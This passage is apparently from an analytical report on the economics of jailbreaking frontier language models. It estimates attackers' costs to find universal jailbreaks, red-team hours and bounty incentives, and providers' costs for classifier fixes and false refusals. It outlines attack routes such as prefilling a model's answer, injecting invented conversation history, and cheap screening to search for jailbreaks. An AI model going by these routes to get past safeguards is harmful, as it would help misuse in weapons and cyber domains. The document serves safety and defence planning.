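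The limit of ten attempts can affect the result because some requests are much harder than others. An attacker who gives up sooner wastes fewer attempts on the hard requests and so needs fewer attempts per success. If every attempt had the same probability *p* of success, the average would be 1/*p* attempts per success whatever the limit.

Miah and colleagues also tested seven attacks that unfold over several messages or rounds. The defence multiplied the attacker's cost by 3.1 for one of them and by 122 for another. The higher figure is very uncertain because it rests on two successes in 120 requests, a rate of 1.7%. A 95% interval for that rate is about 0.2% to 5.9%, which would put the multiplier between about 35 and 1,000. The attacks also weren't designed to beat this defence, and Miah and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew how it worked could try to get around it.

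Averaging the ratio across attacks would be misleading, because an attacker can choose the one that takes the least effort. One rival filter in the study multiplied the effort needed for one attack by 31 and for another by only 1.2. The researchers counted effort in messages for some attacks and in complete attempts for others, so their figures don't show which attack took the least effort. That comparison needs a common unit, such as money.

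### How FAR.AI prices a universal jailbreak

Timm and colleagues measure the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in dollars. They tested the 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations described earlier in three stages, with a separate result for each model and domain:

1. They tried each combination on eight harmful requests per domain and kept it if at least four succeeded.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 other requests and again kept those that succeeded on at least half.
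3. They ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain and counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on at least 75%.

Half the requests are for technical information that is dangerous in itself, and the other half have an openly stated harmful purpose, so a universal jailbreak has to work on both kinds.

The first stage saves money because eight requests are enough to reject most combinations that rarely work. A combination that works on 80% of requests has a 99% chance of passing, while one that works on 10% has a 0.5% chance.

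| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | Average cost to find one at random | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,200 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,200 | 0 |

The $58 and $278 are the researchers' spending divided by the number of jailbreaks they found, which implies that the random search cost about $3,700 in total on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. The full results don't support the claim in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that $58 is enough to develop an attack that works in every domain tested. A combination counted if it was universal in at least one domain, the random ones tended to work in only one, and none was universal for biology on Grok 4.5.

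The counts may be too low. An answer counted as a success only if three automated evaluators agreed that it complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained enough of the harmful details. On 600 answers labelled by humans, this system wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. If it missed that share of every jailbreak's successes, a combination that really worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail the cut-off. In biology, the system missed a third of the harmful answers, so even a combination that worked every time might score only 67%.

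The evaluators probably make fewer mistakes on the complete answers that a strong jailbreak produces, but the lack of biology jailbreaks is still weaker evidence than the other results. Separate evidence suggests that biology was better protected. When biological requests came with no jailbreak, Gemini's service blocked at least 97% of them before the model generated anything, and Grok's blocked more than 80%.

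### Correcting for similar jailbreaks

A real attacker may need only one jailbreak. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost to someone who screens combinations in random order, gives the survivors a full test and stops at the first one that passes. Their formula is

cost = *c* × [8 + 95*s*] × (*V*/*W*) × *R*.

Here *c* is the average price of a request and *s* is the average chance that a combination passes the screen. The full test takes 103 requests, enough to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence. The screen's eight requests count towards that total, which leaves 95. *V* is the number of combinations in the pool, and *W* is the number expected to pass both the screen and the full test, after a discount for less reliable ones. *V*/*W* is therefore the average number of combinations the attacker has to try.

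*R* adjusts for similarity between working combinations. It uses the overlap between each pair, which is the number of building blocks they share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose ten combinations work equally well and each pair has an overlap of 20%. The formula counts them as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 3.6, distinct jailbreaks, so *R* is 10/3.6, or 2.8. If the combinations shared nothing, *R* would be 1, and if they were all identical, it would be 10.

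In a hypothetical search with *R* at 2.8, suppose each request costs 10 cents, 10% of combinations pass the screen and 2% are universal. On average, the attacker makes 17.5 requests per combination, which cost $1.75, and tries 50 combinations, for a total of $87.50. Multiplying by *R* raises the estimate to $245. Without the screen, each combination would cost $10.30 to test and the estimate would be about $1,440.

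The correction for similarity is hard to justify when estimating the attacker's cost. Someone who tries combinations in random order will find one of ten working jailbreaks just as quickly whether or not the ten resemble each other. Similarity matters more to the provider, because one fix is likely to stop several similar jailbreaks. The corrected figures therefore probably overstate what an attacker spends to find a first jailbreak.

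| Model | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | $393 | $316 | $581 |

The choice of method can change which domain looks weakest. Cyber was the cheapest domain on Grok by simple average spending, at $24 per jailbreak, but it is the most expensive of the four in the table. The ranking of the models, however, stayed the same at every setting the researchers tried. Skipping the screen multiplied the estimates for these domains by about five to eleven.

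All these figures include only what the attacker pays for access to the model, not the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit or replacing suspended accounts. A provider that doubled its prices would also double the measured cost of a jailbreak without improving its safeguards.

### What the lower bound means

When no combination worked, Timm and colleagues used the rule of three to estimate an upper bound on the share of combinations that are universal, which here is 0.3%. An attacker would therefore have to try at least 333 combinations on average to find one, which the researchers estimate would cost at least $14,200.

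This is a lower bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. If 0.3% of combinations were universal, about one attacker in ten would find one for a tenth of the average cost or less.

The bound is also a poor measure of a particular model's strength. It mainly reflects the size of the search, so it is the same for every model and domain in which the search found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini. It is also $14,200 whether or not the attacker screens combinations first. But under the researchers' formula, screening should make an unsuccessful combination about 13 times cheaper to test, because it takes 8 requests instead of 103. An attacker who screened might therefore complete the same search for about $1,100.

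FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), compares the $14,200 with Grok's $58 to get a gap of more than a hundredfold. The number of jailbreaks found is a safer basis for comparison because it doesn't depend on prices. Universal jailbreaks made up 6.3% of the random combinations on Grok and 1.8% on Gemini, compared with at most 0.3% on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They were at least 21 times as common on Grok and at least six times as common on Gemini. The difference predates Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, since the same tests also found no universal jailbreaks on the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

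### What expertise changes

An attacker with the red-teamer's experience would have found a universal jailbreak much faster. On Grok, 77% of the expert combinations were universal in at least one domain, so the attacker would usually need one or two tries, compared with about 16 for random search. On Gemini, 46% were universal, so the attacker would need about two tries instead of 56. The expert combinations were also more likely to work in three or more domains. With so few tries, access to the model would cost very little, and the main expense would be the expert's time, which the dollar figures leave out.

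Even these results may understate what an expert could do, because a real attacker could concentrate on whatever worked. The red-teamer had to spread the 500 combinations evenly across the 23 core strategies and didn't tailor them to any model or domain.

An attacker wouldn't need a jailbreak for a few requests. Timm and colleagues asked each model the 180 technical questions ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the questions, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none.

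The tests left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, acknowledged in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the tests were deliberately not the hardest possible. Timm and colleagues explain that an adaptive search is affordable for a handful of prompts but would have been far too expensive for 1,500 combinations and hundreds of requests. An attacker may need only one success, so they don't face the same problem. Researchers led by Davies of the UK AI Security Institute published an automated attack of this kind in February 2026.

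### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures an attacker's effort by the time the institute's experts need to find a universal jailbreak. That time rose about 40-fold, from 10 minutes to more than seven hours, between the two models Davies compared in his talk, which were released six months apart. Both tests concerned biological misuse, and in the later one the expert had to develop a new jailbreak.

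At a hypothetical $200 an hour, the expert's time would have cost about $33 for the earlier model and $1,400 for the later one. Both are small sums for an organised group, but the skill may be harder to get than the money. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack.

Each time comes from a single test, so luck may explain part of the difference. If the time needed to find a jailbreak varied as randomly as the wait for a rare event, two equally robust models would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time. The need for a new jailbreak also suggests a real improvement.

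The expert spent the seven hours finding the jailbreak, which only the first attacker has to do. If the expert published the jailbreak, the next person might need only minutes to use it, until the provider fixed it. A provider that reports a long time to jailbreak should therefore also report how quickly it detects and fixes the jailbreaks that people discover.

The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and reports that these jailbreaks produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. But Cunningham and colleagues measured large losses of accuracy for two techniques. The loss may depend on the model as well as the technique, since Timm and colleagues cite recent research in which it disappeared as models became more capable. If that continues, the cost per bypass will approach the cost per useful answer, and providers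 won't be able to count on jailbreaks making answers worse.

### Jailbreaks in models that passed

Five days after FAR.AI launched its leaderboard, Gleave reported a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had passed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that the jailbreak got the model to help with cyberattacks. They don't say who found it or what the search cost, so it isn't clear whether that was more or less than $14,200.

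This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result, which covers only fixed attacks built from its own list. But it shows that the lower bound shouldn't be quoted as the minimum price of breaking GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that passes has met a minimum standard, and its provider still needs to test it against adaptive attacks and skilled people.

Jailbreaks that aren't universal also matter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak that worked only on a narrow set of cyber requests. FAR.AI's method would not count such a jailbreak, however easy it was to find, because it doesn't work on most of the domain.

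The security company F5, which runs its own monthly evaluations, found the same best and worst models as FAR.AI. *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 entered F5's August security ranking at the top and Grok 4.5 entered at the bottom. The newer Grok 4.7 was third in F5's undated *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. F5's scores don't measure cost and can't be converted into FAR.AI's dollar figures, but the change suggests that the $58 for Grok 4.5 may be a poor guide to the cost of bypassing later versions of Grok.

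### What bounties reveal about price

The size of a bounty is a poor guide to what a jailbreak costs to find. If a provider offered $20,000 and a researcher expected a 10% chance of winning it, the researcher could justify only $2,000 worth of effort. An unclaimed bounty therefore doesn't show that someone willing to spend $20,000 would fail.

A paid bounty shows that at least one person found a jailbreak, but the payment can be well above or below the value of the work it took. The winner may be unusually skilled, or may enjoy the work and want the recognition. The payment also leaves out the effort of everyone who failed, such as the thousands who took part in Anthropic's public demonstration without finding a universal jailbreak.

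The rules of a bounty programme affect who takes part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain that OpenAI and Anthropic require researchers to apply for their weapons-related programmes and sign confidentiality agreements, and grade submissions against rubrics the researchers can't see. The risk of an unfavourable grade makes the bounty worth less to a researcher. Some people objected publicly to the confidentiality terms of OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5, and one said the work was in their field but signing was a lot to ask. A bounty can therefore go unclaimed because capable people stayed away. Anthropic's programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 pays nothing, so its reward doesn't indicate how much work those jailbreaks take to find.

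The price on a black market could be very different again. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's concern that without well-paid legal channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak instead of reporting it. A buyer with FAR.AI's tools would have little reason to pay thousands of dollars for a jailbreak that costs $58 to find, or to target a well-defended model if a weaker one would do. But if only a few people could break a model the buyer needed, they could charge far more than the search had cost them. The price would also depend on how long the buyer expected the jailbreak to work. FAR.AI says in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that its figures measure the difficulty of finding an attack, not its market price.

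Providers could learn more about cost from their bounty programmes by asking every participant, including those who fail, to record their hours and spending. Dividing the totals by the number of jailbreaks found would give the average time and money needed to find one, for people with that level of skill.

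## Estimating what a fix costs the provider

A provider can respond to a jailbreak by retraining a classifier, adding a layer, lowering a threshold or removing the feature the attack depends on. All of these cost money, but only part of the cost appears on a bill.

| Cost | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Computation | Extra computation per request, as a percentage of what the model itself uses |
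| Delay | Extra waiting time before the answer starts, and any pauses after that |
| False refusals | Number of harmless requests blocked or sent to a weaker model, multiplied by the average loss from each |
| Lost features | Number of customers who used the feature, and the work of replacing it |
| Staff and red-teaming | Salaries, bounties and hours of testing |
| Upkeep | Retraining and retesting when attacks, rules or models change |

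The best public figures are for computation. Most are Anthropic's own figures for several versions of its classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues presented the later versions at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed conference, but reviewers wouldn't normally be able to check numbers from a company's live traffic.

### Successive versions of one defence

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that a pair of input and output classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers applied a cost per token (a word or part of a word) to a random sample of live queries and assumed an efficient implementation, so the figure is a projection.

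The classifiers also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is only 19 conversations, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The choice of topics mattered much more than sampling error. This version blocked only information about chemical weapons. A version built with the same method that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic. An earlier prototype, tuned for robustness above all, refused about 44%.

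Cunningham and colleagues later built their own version of the older pair and compared it with three newer designs.

| Design | Computation (older pair = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier cost more because it used a larger model to read the answers. The cascade was 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier, and the production system was about eight times cheaper than the cascade.

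Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the production system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025 and reports an 87% drop in refusals. The two figures aren't comparable, because the 0.38% was an increase in refusals across conversations, for a filter that covered only chemical weapons, while the 0.05% is the share of individual queries refused by a filter with wider coverage. Compared with the rebuilt older pair, the production system's refusal rate is about a third lower. The production system also refused more than the two designs before it, so some of the saving in computation may have led to more refusals for users.

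Anthropic estimates that the production system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. A rough check supports this, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%. But the percentage depends on the model as well as the filter, and the same filter would add half the percentage to a model that costs twice as much to run. For a provider that spends $100 million a year running its models, a 23.7% overhead would cost $23.7 million and a 1% overhead would cost $1 million.

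### How cascades and probes save computation

In a cascade, a cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier. If screening an exchange costs *c*₁, the larger classifier costs *c*₂, and the screener passes on a share *e* of exchanges, the average cost per exchange is

*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂.

In Anthropic's cascade, the larger classifier cost about three times as much as the screener and processed about 10% of traffic. If the screener's cost is 1, the average cost of the cascade is 1 + 0.1 × 3, or 1.3. The screener therefore accounts for 1/1.3, or about 77%, of the total. Sending all traffic to the larger classifier would cost 3, which should be about 2.3 times as much as the cascade.

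The reported 5.4-fold saving includes improvements other than the cascade. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold saving to the updated larger classifier alone, which leaves a factor of only 1.8 for the cascade. That is less than the calculated saving, perhaps because the published figures are rounded. A provider that copied only the cascade shouldn't expect to save as much as Anthropic did.

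The screener can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because the larger classifier makes the final decision. A system that refused everything the screener flagged would turn away 10% of requests. Misses are more serious, because the larger classifier never checks what the screener lets through. The researchers therefore set the screener's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test sets.

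The screener accounted for most of the cost, so improving the larger classifier further would have saved little. Even if that classifier had been free, the average cost would only have fallen from 1.3 to 1. The production system instead replaces the screener with a probe. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

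The probe costs almost nothing and 5.5% of traffic goes to the larger classifier, so the average cost is 0.055 × 3, or 0.165. This is about an eighth of the cascade's 1.3, which matches the saving Anthropic reports.

The cost now depends almost entirely on how much traffic the probe passes to the larger classifier. In tests on stored exchanges, the two combined were more robust than the larger classifier alone and cost a hundredth as much. On live traffic, where Anthropic chose to have the probe pass on 5.5%, the cost is closer to an eighteenth.

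By itself, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Averaging its score with the larger classifier's may correct some of these mistakes, but a provider should measure refusals among scientists separately before adopting a similar design.

### Delay

A filter could check the whole answer before showing any of it to the user. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, the user would wait 20 seconds to see the first word of a 1,000-token answer. Anthropic's classifiers spare most users this wait by scoring the text as the model writes it.

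Users whose requests trigger the filter may wait longer. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* explains that when one model declines a request and another takes over, the wait for the first text includes the time spent on the declined attempt. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic tries to send later messages in the conversation straight to the replacement model, which avoids repeating the delay and expense.

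Published figures for delay are much scarcer than those for computation, so a provider will usually have to measure delay itself. It can compare waiting times with the filter on and off, both for typical requests and for the slowest 1%. An average could hide long waits for the few people whose requests go to a second classifier.

### What a false refusal costs

Before launching a new filter, a provider can estimate how many false refusals it would cause by running it in the background, where it scores live requests without blocking them, and reviewing a sample of the requests it flags. Cunningham and colleagues ran the production system this way. The cost of each false refusal is much harder to estimate.

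The best evidence on how users react to refusals comes from Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*. Because language models are partly random, they sometimes answer a prompt and sometimes refuse a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared such cases in public chat logs to estimate how much a refusal reduces the chance that the user sends another message. He had precise enough data for 13 combinations of a model and a group of conversations. A refusal reduced that chance by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of them, and he found no clear effect in the other six.

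Users of Koala-13B, an older open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but only about 3 points less likely once Kireyev compared similar prompts. People who send risky prompts often leave early whatever the model does, so a provider that compared refused users with everyone else could greatly overestimate the damage from refusals.

The loss from a refusal also depends on who is using the model. For GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points among general users and 2.9 points in conversations chosen for risky prompts, so a provider would do better to repeat the analysis on its own logs than to use someone else's figure. Kireyev estimates that labelling 30,000 conversations would cost about $9 in API charges.

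His results cover only part of the cost of a false refusal. They include justified refusals as well as mistaken ones, most of the models are several years old, and many of the users were enthusiasts or testers. They also measure whether someone continued a conversation, not whether they cancelled a subscription.

A user who keeps chatting after a refusal may just be retrying the request. In one group of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. Each retry uses more computation, and a provider that tracks only message counts could mistake retries for healthy engagement.

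The provider in the earlier example handles 1 billion requests a month and wrongly refuses about 500,000. If every false refusal leads to one retry at a cost of 1 cent, the retries cost $5,000 a month. If one false refusal in 1,000 makes someone cancel a $20 monthly subscription a year early, the provider loses $120,000 in revenue from each month's refusals, or $1.2 million if it is one in 100.

The cancellation rate therefore matters far more than the cost of retries, but there seems to be no public measurement of it. A provider could estimate it by comparing customers whose harmless requests scored just above the blocking threshold with customers whose requests scored just below. The two groups should be similar, so a difference in renewals several months later would probably be due to the refusals. The provider wouldn't have to answer any request it would normally block.

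Some refusals annoy users more than others. In an experiment with 480 participants, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (*Let Them Down Easy!*, 2025) found that giving general information without actionable details reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Better wording may therefore cheaply reduce what a cautious filter costs the provider. However, partial answers carry some risk, and the study measured opinions rather than spending.

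Averages also hide the losses from professional users. An immunologist reported that Claude Fable 5's safeguards triggered on standard cancer terminology, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*. A laboratory that can't rely on a model for its main work may cancel its whole contract, including access for staff whose requests were never refused.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the company's verification programmes for legitimate security and life-science work. These can recover some of the lost work, but Anthropic has to vet applicants and customers have to spend time applying. The programmes can also lag behind new models. Opus 5.5 wasn't available in the cybersecurity programme, so even a verified security team would have had to use an older model.

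A fallback to a weaker model gives the customer an answer and usually costs the provider less than losing the customer. Anthropic charges for that answer at the weaker model's rate. Fable 5 launched at twice the price of Opus 4.8, so falling back to Opus 4.8 halves the revenue from an answer of the same length, though the weaker model should also cost less to run. The customer may get a worse answer, which won't appear in the provider's count of refusals.

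Anthropic also gives up some revenue by crediting customers who retry on another model. Each model has its own stored copy of a conversation, so without the credit, these customers would pay to store the same text twice, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*.

The provider can pass part of the cost to customers. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for a request refused before any output if it triggered the classifiers for biology, the development of competing AI models or attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning. It doesn't charge if the request triggered the cybersecurity or general-harm classifiers. The company says charging disrupts large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and it says it chose categories with few false positives.

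Charging for refused requests makes failed attacks more expensive, but it also charges innocent users whose requests are refused by mistake. At $10 per million tokens, a biologist who submitted 500,000 tokens of documents and was mistakenly refused would pay $5.

### Removing a feature that attackers use

A fix can remove a feature that developers use, as the dispute over prefilling shows. Prefilling lets a developer write the start of the model's answer, which the model then continues. For example, a developer might start the answer with a bracket so that the model produces data in a format other software can read. But an attacker can use prefilling to start the answer as though the model had already agreed to help, which makes a refusal less likely.

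OpenAI disabled prefilling in its API. In an online discussion, one of its employees gave safety as the reason and urged Anthropic to do the same, while acknowledging that customers love the extra control. The employee hoped that all the major providers would drop the feature, because a holdout makes the others more likely to restore it. A provider that drops prefilling alone may lose customers to a rival that still offers it, so the fix would cost each company less if they all adopted it.

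A critic replied that other measures would provide more protection for the same cost. The critic also thought companies generally shouldn't prioritize jailbreak resistance over other concerns at that stage, except as practice for future problems. According to another reply, Anthropic allowed prefilling partly because it believed its classifiers were robust to it. Even if that was right, prefilling could still weaken the model's refusals on topics the classifiers didn't cover.

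The disagreement is about how many bypasses prefilling adds beyond those attackers could get by other means. Someone in the discussion ran an informal test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with questions about hazardous biology. When the tester entered 100 invented exchanges through the API as if they had really happened, the model declined to answer only 1.5% of the time, but it declined every time when the tester pasted them in as ordinary text.

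This concerns invented conversation history, which OpenAI also allowed, rather than a partly written answer, so removing prefilling in OpenAI's sense would not fix that weakness. To value the fix properly, a provider would need to run the same attacks on the full system with and without prefilling, and find out how many customers use the feature for legitimate work.

Anthropic has since dropped general support for prefilling. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), release notes for a tool for building AI agents, reports that Claude 4.6 and later models don't support it. Requests that ended with the model's own message had been failing silently or reaching the API in the wrong form, so Agno added a user message to the end of them. This lets the requests through but doesn't restore developers' control over how the answer starts. Anthropic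 tells developers to control the format with other features, such as structured outputs.

Removing a feature can also affect people who never chose to use it. In a forum post titled *Bug*, a user reported that a session in Google's Antigravity coding tool used 130 credits and crashed without producing anything useful. The user suspected that the tool had mistakenly put the model's message last, which the API treated as a prefill. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, a Databricks customer reported the same error with Claude Opus 4.7. Two complaints aren't enough to estimate the total cost, but before removing a feature, a provider could estimate it by counting the live requests that would fail.

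Anthropic's change doesn't settle the dispute, because a company can drop a feature for reasons other than safety. Anthropic also kept a narrow version of the feature. If a refusal stops a model partway through an answer, a developer can sometimes send the partial answer to another model to continue. The developer has to include a token that expires after five minutes and works only for the organisation that received the refusal. Restricting a feature this way may preserve some of its value for customers with less risk than leaving it open to everyone.

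### Staff, red-teaming and upkeep

Bounty payments are a small part of what testing costs. Anthropic's first bounty programme for its classifiers paid out $95,000, and the researchers estimated that participants spent about 4,720 hours on it. That is roughly $20 an hour, a low rate for skilled security work, because most of the money went to people whose attacks at least partly succeeded. The programme also needed staff to choose 405 participants from 800 applicants, investigate their reports and maintain the system under attack.

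A provider that paid for testers' time would spend more. Red-teamers tested the production system for an estimated 1,736 hours. At the hypothetical rate of $200 an hour used earlier, one round of tests would cost about $347,000.

Engineering may cost even more. The paper on the newer classifiers has 29 authors, though some only advised or managed. Anthropic hasn't published what the work cost, but ten full-time engineers at a hypothetical $500,000 each, including overheads, would cost $5 million a year.

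A probe reads the activations of one model, so the provider has to train and test a new probe whenever it replaces that model. Training is fairly cheap, since Cunningham and colleagues needed only about a quarter of their data and could train several probes at once. They found it more efficient to recompute the activations during training than to store and reload them. A separate classifier reads only text, so a provider can move it to a new model more easily, but it costs more to run.

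The software around the classifiers needs maintenance too. During the first bounty programme, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Cunningham and colleagues also recommend repeating human red-teaming, because developers who rely on synthetic tests can end up with a filter that does well only on those tests.

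Providers also have to correct filters that block too much. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. It did this by rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts and updating the training data, according to Punto Informatico's *Fable 5*. A provider that launches with a very cautious filter should therefore budget for a second round of development soon afterwards.

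Large providers can absorb these fixed costs more easily. Engineering that costs $5 million adds about 0.04 cents to each request for a provider that handles 12 billion requests a year, but about 42 cents for one that handles 12 million, which could be more than the answer costs to produce. A small provider may have to rent a general-purpose classifier, which it can't adapt to new attacks as quickly.

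## Deciding whether a fix is worth its cost

A provider that has measured its bypass rate and priced a fix can compare the two in dollars. Over a month, the fix pays for the provider if

*V* · *a* · (*r*₀ − *r*₁) · *u* · *h* · *s* > *V* · (1 − *a*) · (*f*₁ − *f*₀) · *c* + *K*.

The left side is the harm prevented by the fix that the provider would otherwise have paid for. The number of bypasses prevented is the number of requests, *V*, times the hostile share, *a*, times the fall in the bypass rate from *r*₀ to *r*₁. Each bypass would have done harm worth *h* on average. Only a share *u* of that harm counts, because the attacker could have done the rest with other tools. The provider bears a share *s* of what remains, for example through lawsuits, fines and lost customers.

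Most bypasses probably cause no harm, so *h* is an average over many harmless cases and a few bad ones. An *h* of $200 could mean that one bypass in 5,000 causes $1 million of damage.

The right side is the cost of the fix. The false-refusal rate rises from *f*₀ to *f*₁, each false refusal costs *c*, and *K* is the monthly cost of computation and staff, including a share of any development cost.

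Society's version of the rule drops *s*, because harm to a stranger counts as much as harm to the provider. Strictly, *c* should change too, because society can lose more or less from a false refusal than the provider does. A biologist who gets a false refusal may lose an afternoon's work while the provider loses a few cents. If the biologist moves to a rival, the provider loses a subscription but society loses very little. The example below still uses one value of *c* for both rules.

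### A worked example

All the inputs here are invented, including those carried over from the earlier example of a provider with a billion requests a month.

| Input | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Requests a month, *V* | 1 billion |
| Hostile share, *a* | 1 in 10,000 |
| Bypass rate, *r*₀ to *r*₁ | 5% to 1% |
| Share of harm not obtainable elsewhere, *u* | 0.5 |
| Share of harm the provider bears, *s* | 0.2 |
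| Rise in false-refusal rate, *f*₁ − *f*₀ | 0.05 percentage points |
| Cost of each false refusal, *c* | $0.05 |
| Computation and staff, *K* | $200,000 a month |

The fix prevents 4,000 bypasses a month and adds about 500,000 false refusals. Those refusals cost $25,000, bringing the fix's total cost to $225,000 a month. Whether the fix is worth that much depends on how much harm each bypass causes.

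| Harm per bypass, *h* | Benefit to the provider | Benefit to society | Which rule favours the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $20,000 | $100,000 | Neither |
| $200 | $80,000 | $400,000 | Society's only |
| $1,000 | $400,000 | $2,000,000 | Both |

A fix breaks even for society when *h* is $112.50 and for the provider when *h* is $562.50, which is five times as high because the provider bears a fifth of the harm. Between those values, the provider saves money by leaving the jailbreak in place, even though fixing it would be a net benefit to society.

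The result is also sensitive to *c*, for which there is no good public estimate. A value of $0.05 would fit a provider that spends 1 cent on a retry after each false refusal and loses $240 of subscription revenue after one in 6,000. If the provider lost a subscription after one false refusal in 1,000, *c* would be $0.25 and the break-even point would rise to about $810. At one in 100, the break-even point would be about $3,500.

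Some fixes aren't worth using because they refuse too many harmless requests. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) compared defences for models that read both pictures and text. One of them, SAGE, used a single model call and was the cheapest per request, but in some tests on Google's Gemini models it refused between 76% and 100% of harmless requests. If each false refusal costs 5 cents, a rise of 76 percentage points would cost the provider in the example $38 million a month, so the defence wouldn't be worth using even if its computation were free. For ordinary text filters, Xin and colleagues concluded that differences in delay and price weren't prohibitive.

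### Comparing a fix with the alternatives

The rule compares a fix with doing nothing, so it can make an expensive fix look better than it is. In the earlier example, the provider could lower its threshold instead. That would halve the bypass rate to 2.5% and add the same 500,000 false refusals, with almost no spending on computation or staff. The table shows the monthly gain or loss from each option.

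| Harm per bypass | Provider, lower threshold | Provider, fix | Society, lower threshold | Society, fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | −$12,500 | −$205,000 | +$37,500 | −$125,000 |
| $200 | +$25,000 | −$145,000 | +$225,000 | +$175,000 |
| $1,000 | +$225,000 | +$175,000 | +$1,225,000 | +$1,775,000 |

At $200 per bypass, the full fix is worth its cost to society, but lowering the threshold is worth more. At $1,000, the full fix is best for society, but the provider still makes more by lowering the threshold. The full fix becomes the better option for society above about $267 and for the provider above about $1,333. A provider could therefore truthfully report that it had acted on a serious jailbreak even though it had chosen a weaker remedy than the public would want.

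### Attackers who find a new route

The rule holds the number of hostile requests constant, but attackers who hit a new block often try again. If attackers in the example doubled their attempts to 200,000, a 1% success rate would produce 2,000 bypasses. The fix would then prevent 3,000 bypasses instead of 4,000, and the provider's break-even point would rise from $562.50 to $750. If they made five times as many attempts, the fix would prevent no bypasses, even though the bypass rate would still fall by four fifths. A provider should therefore check the number of bypasses as well as the rate.

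A fix may also stop working. Suppose $150,000 of the monthly *K* is a development cost of $1.8 million spread over a year. If attackers got around the fix after three months, development would cost $600,000 for each month of use, bringing the total to $675,000 a month. The provider would then break even only at about $1,690 per bypass, so the fix that passed both rules at $1,000 would pass only society's rule.

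How long a fix lasts depends partly on how many related attacks it stops. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) works out the difference for a simple case in which a tester draws one attack at random each round. Its formula implies that if there are 100 attacks and each needs its own fix, the tester needs about 519 rounds on average to close them all. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each fix closes a whole family, the average drops to about 29. A provider could therefore justify paying several times as much for a fix that covers a family as for one that blocks a single prompt.

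Both averages assume that every repair works and that later updates don't undo it. Majumdar and Chavan also show that if the set of possible attacks keeps growing, for example because the model accepts longer conversations, a defence can eventually stop each attack and still always have some gaps.

### When faster repair is better than prevention

In Majumdar and Chavan's main model, a defender divides a budget between finding weaknesses before attackers do and repairing them after an attack. The model is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other responds. The defender chooses *m*, the rate at which its testers find a weakness, and *μ*, the rate at which it repairs a weakness that attackers are already using. The attacker observes both rates and decides how hard to search.

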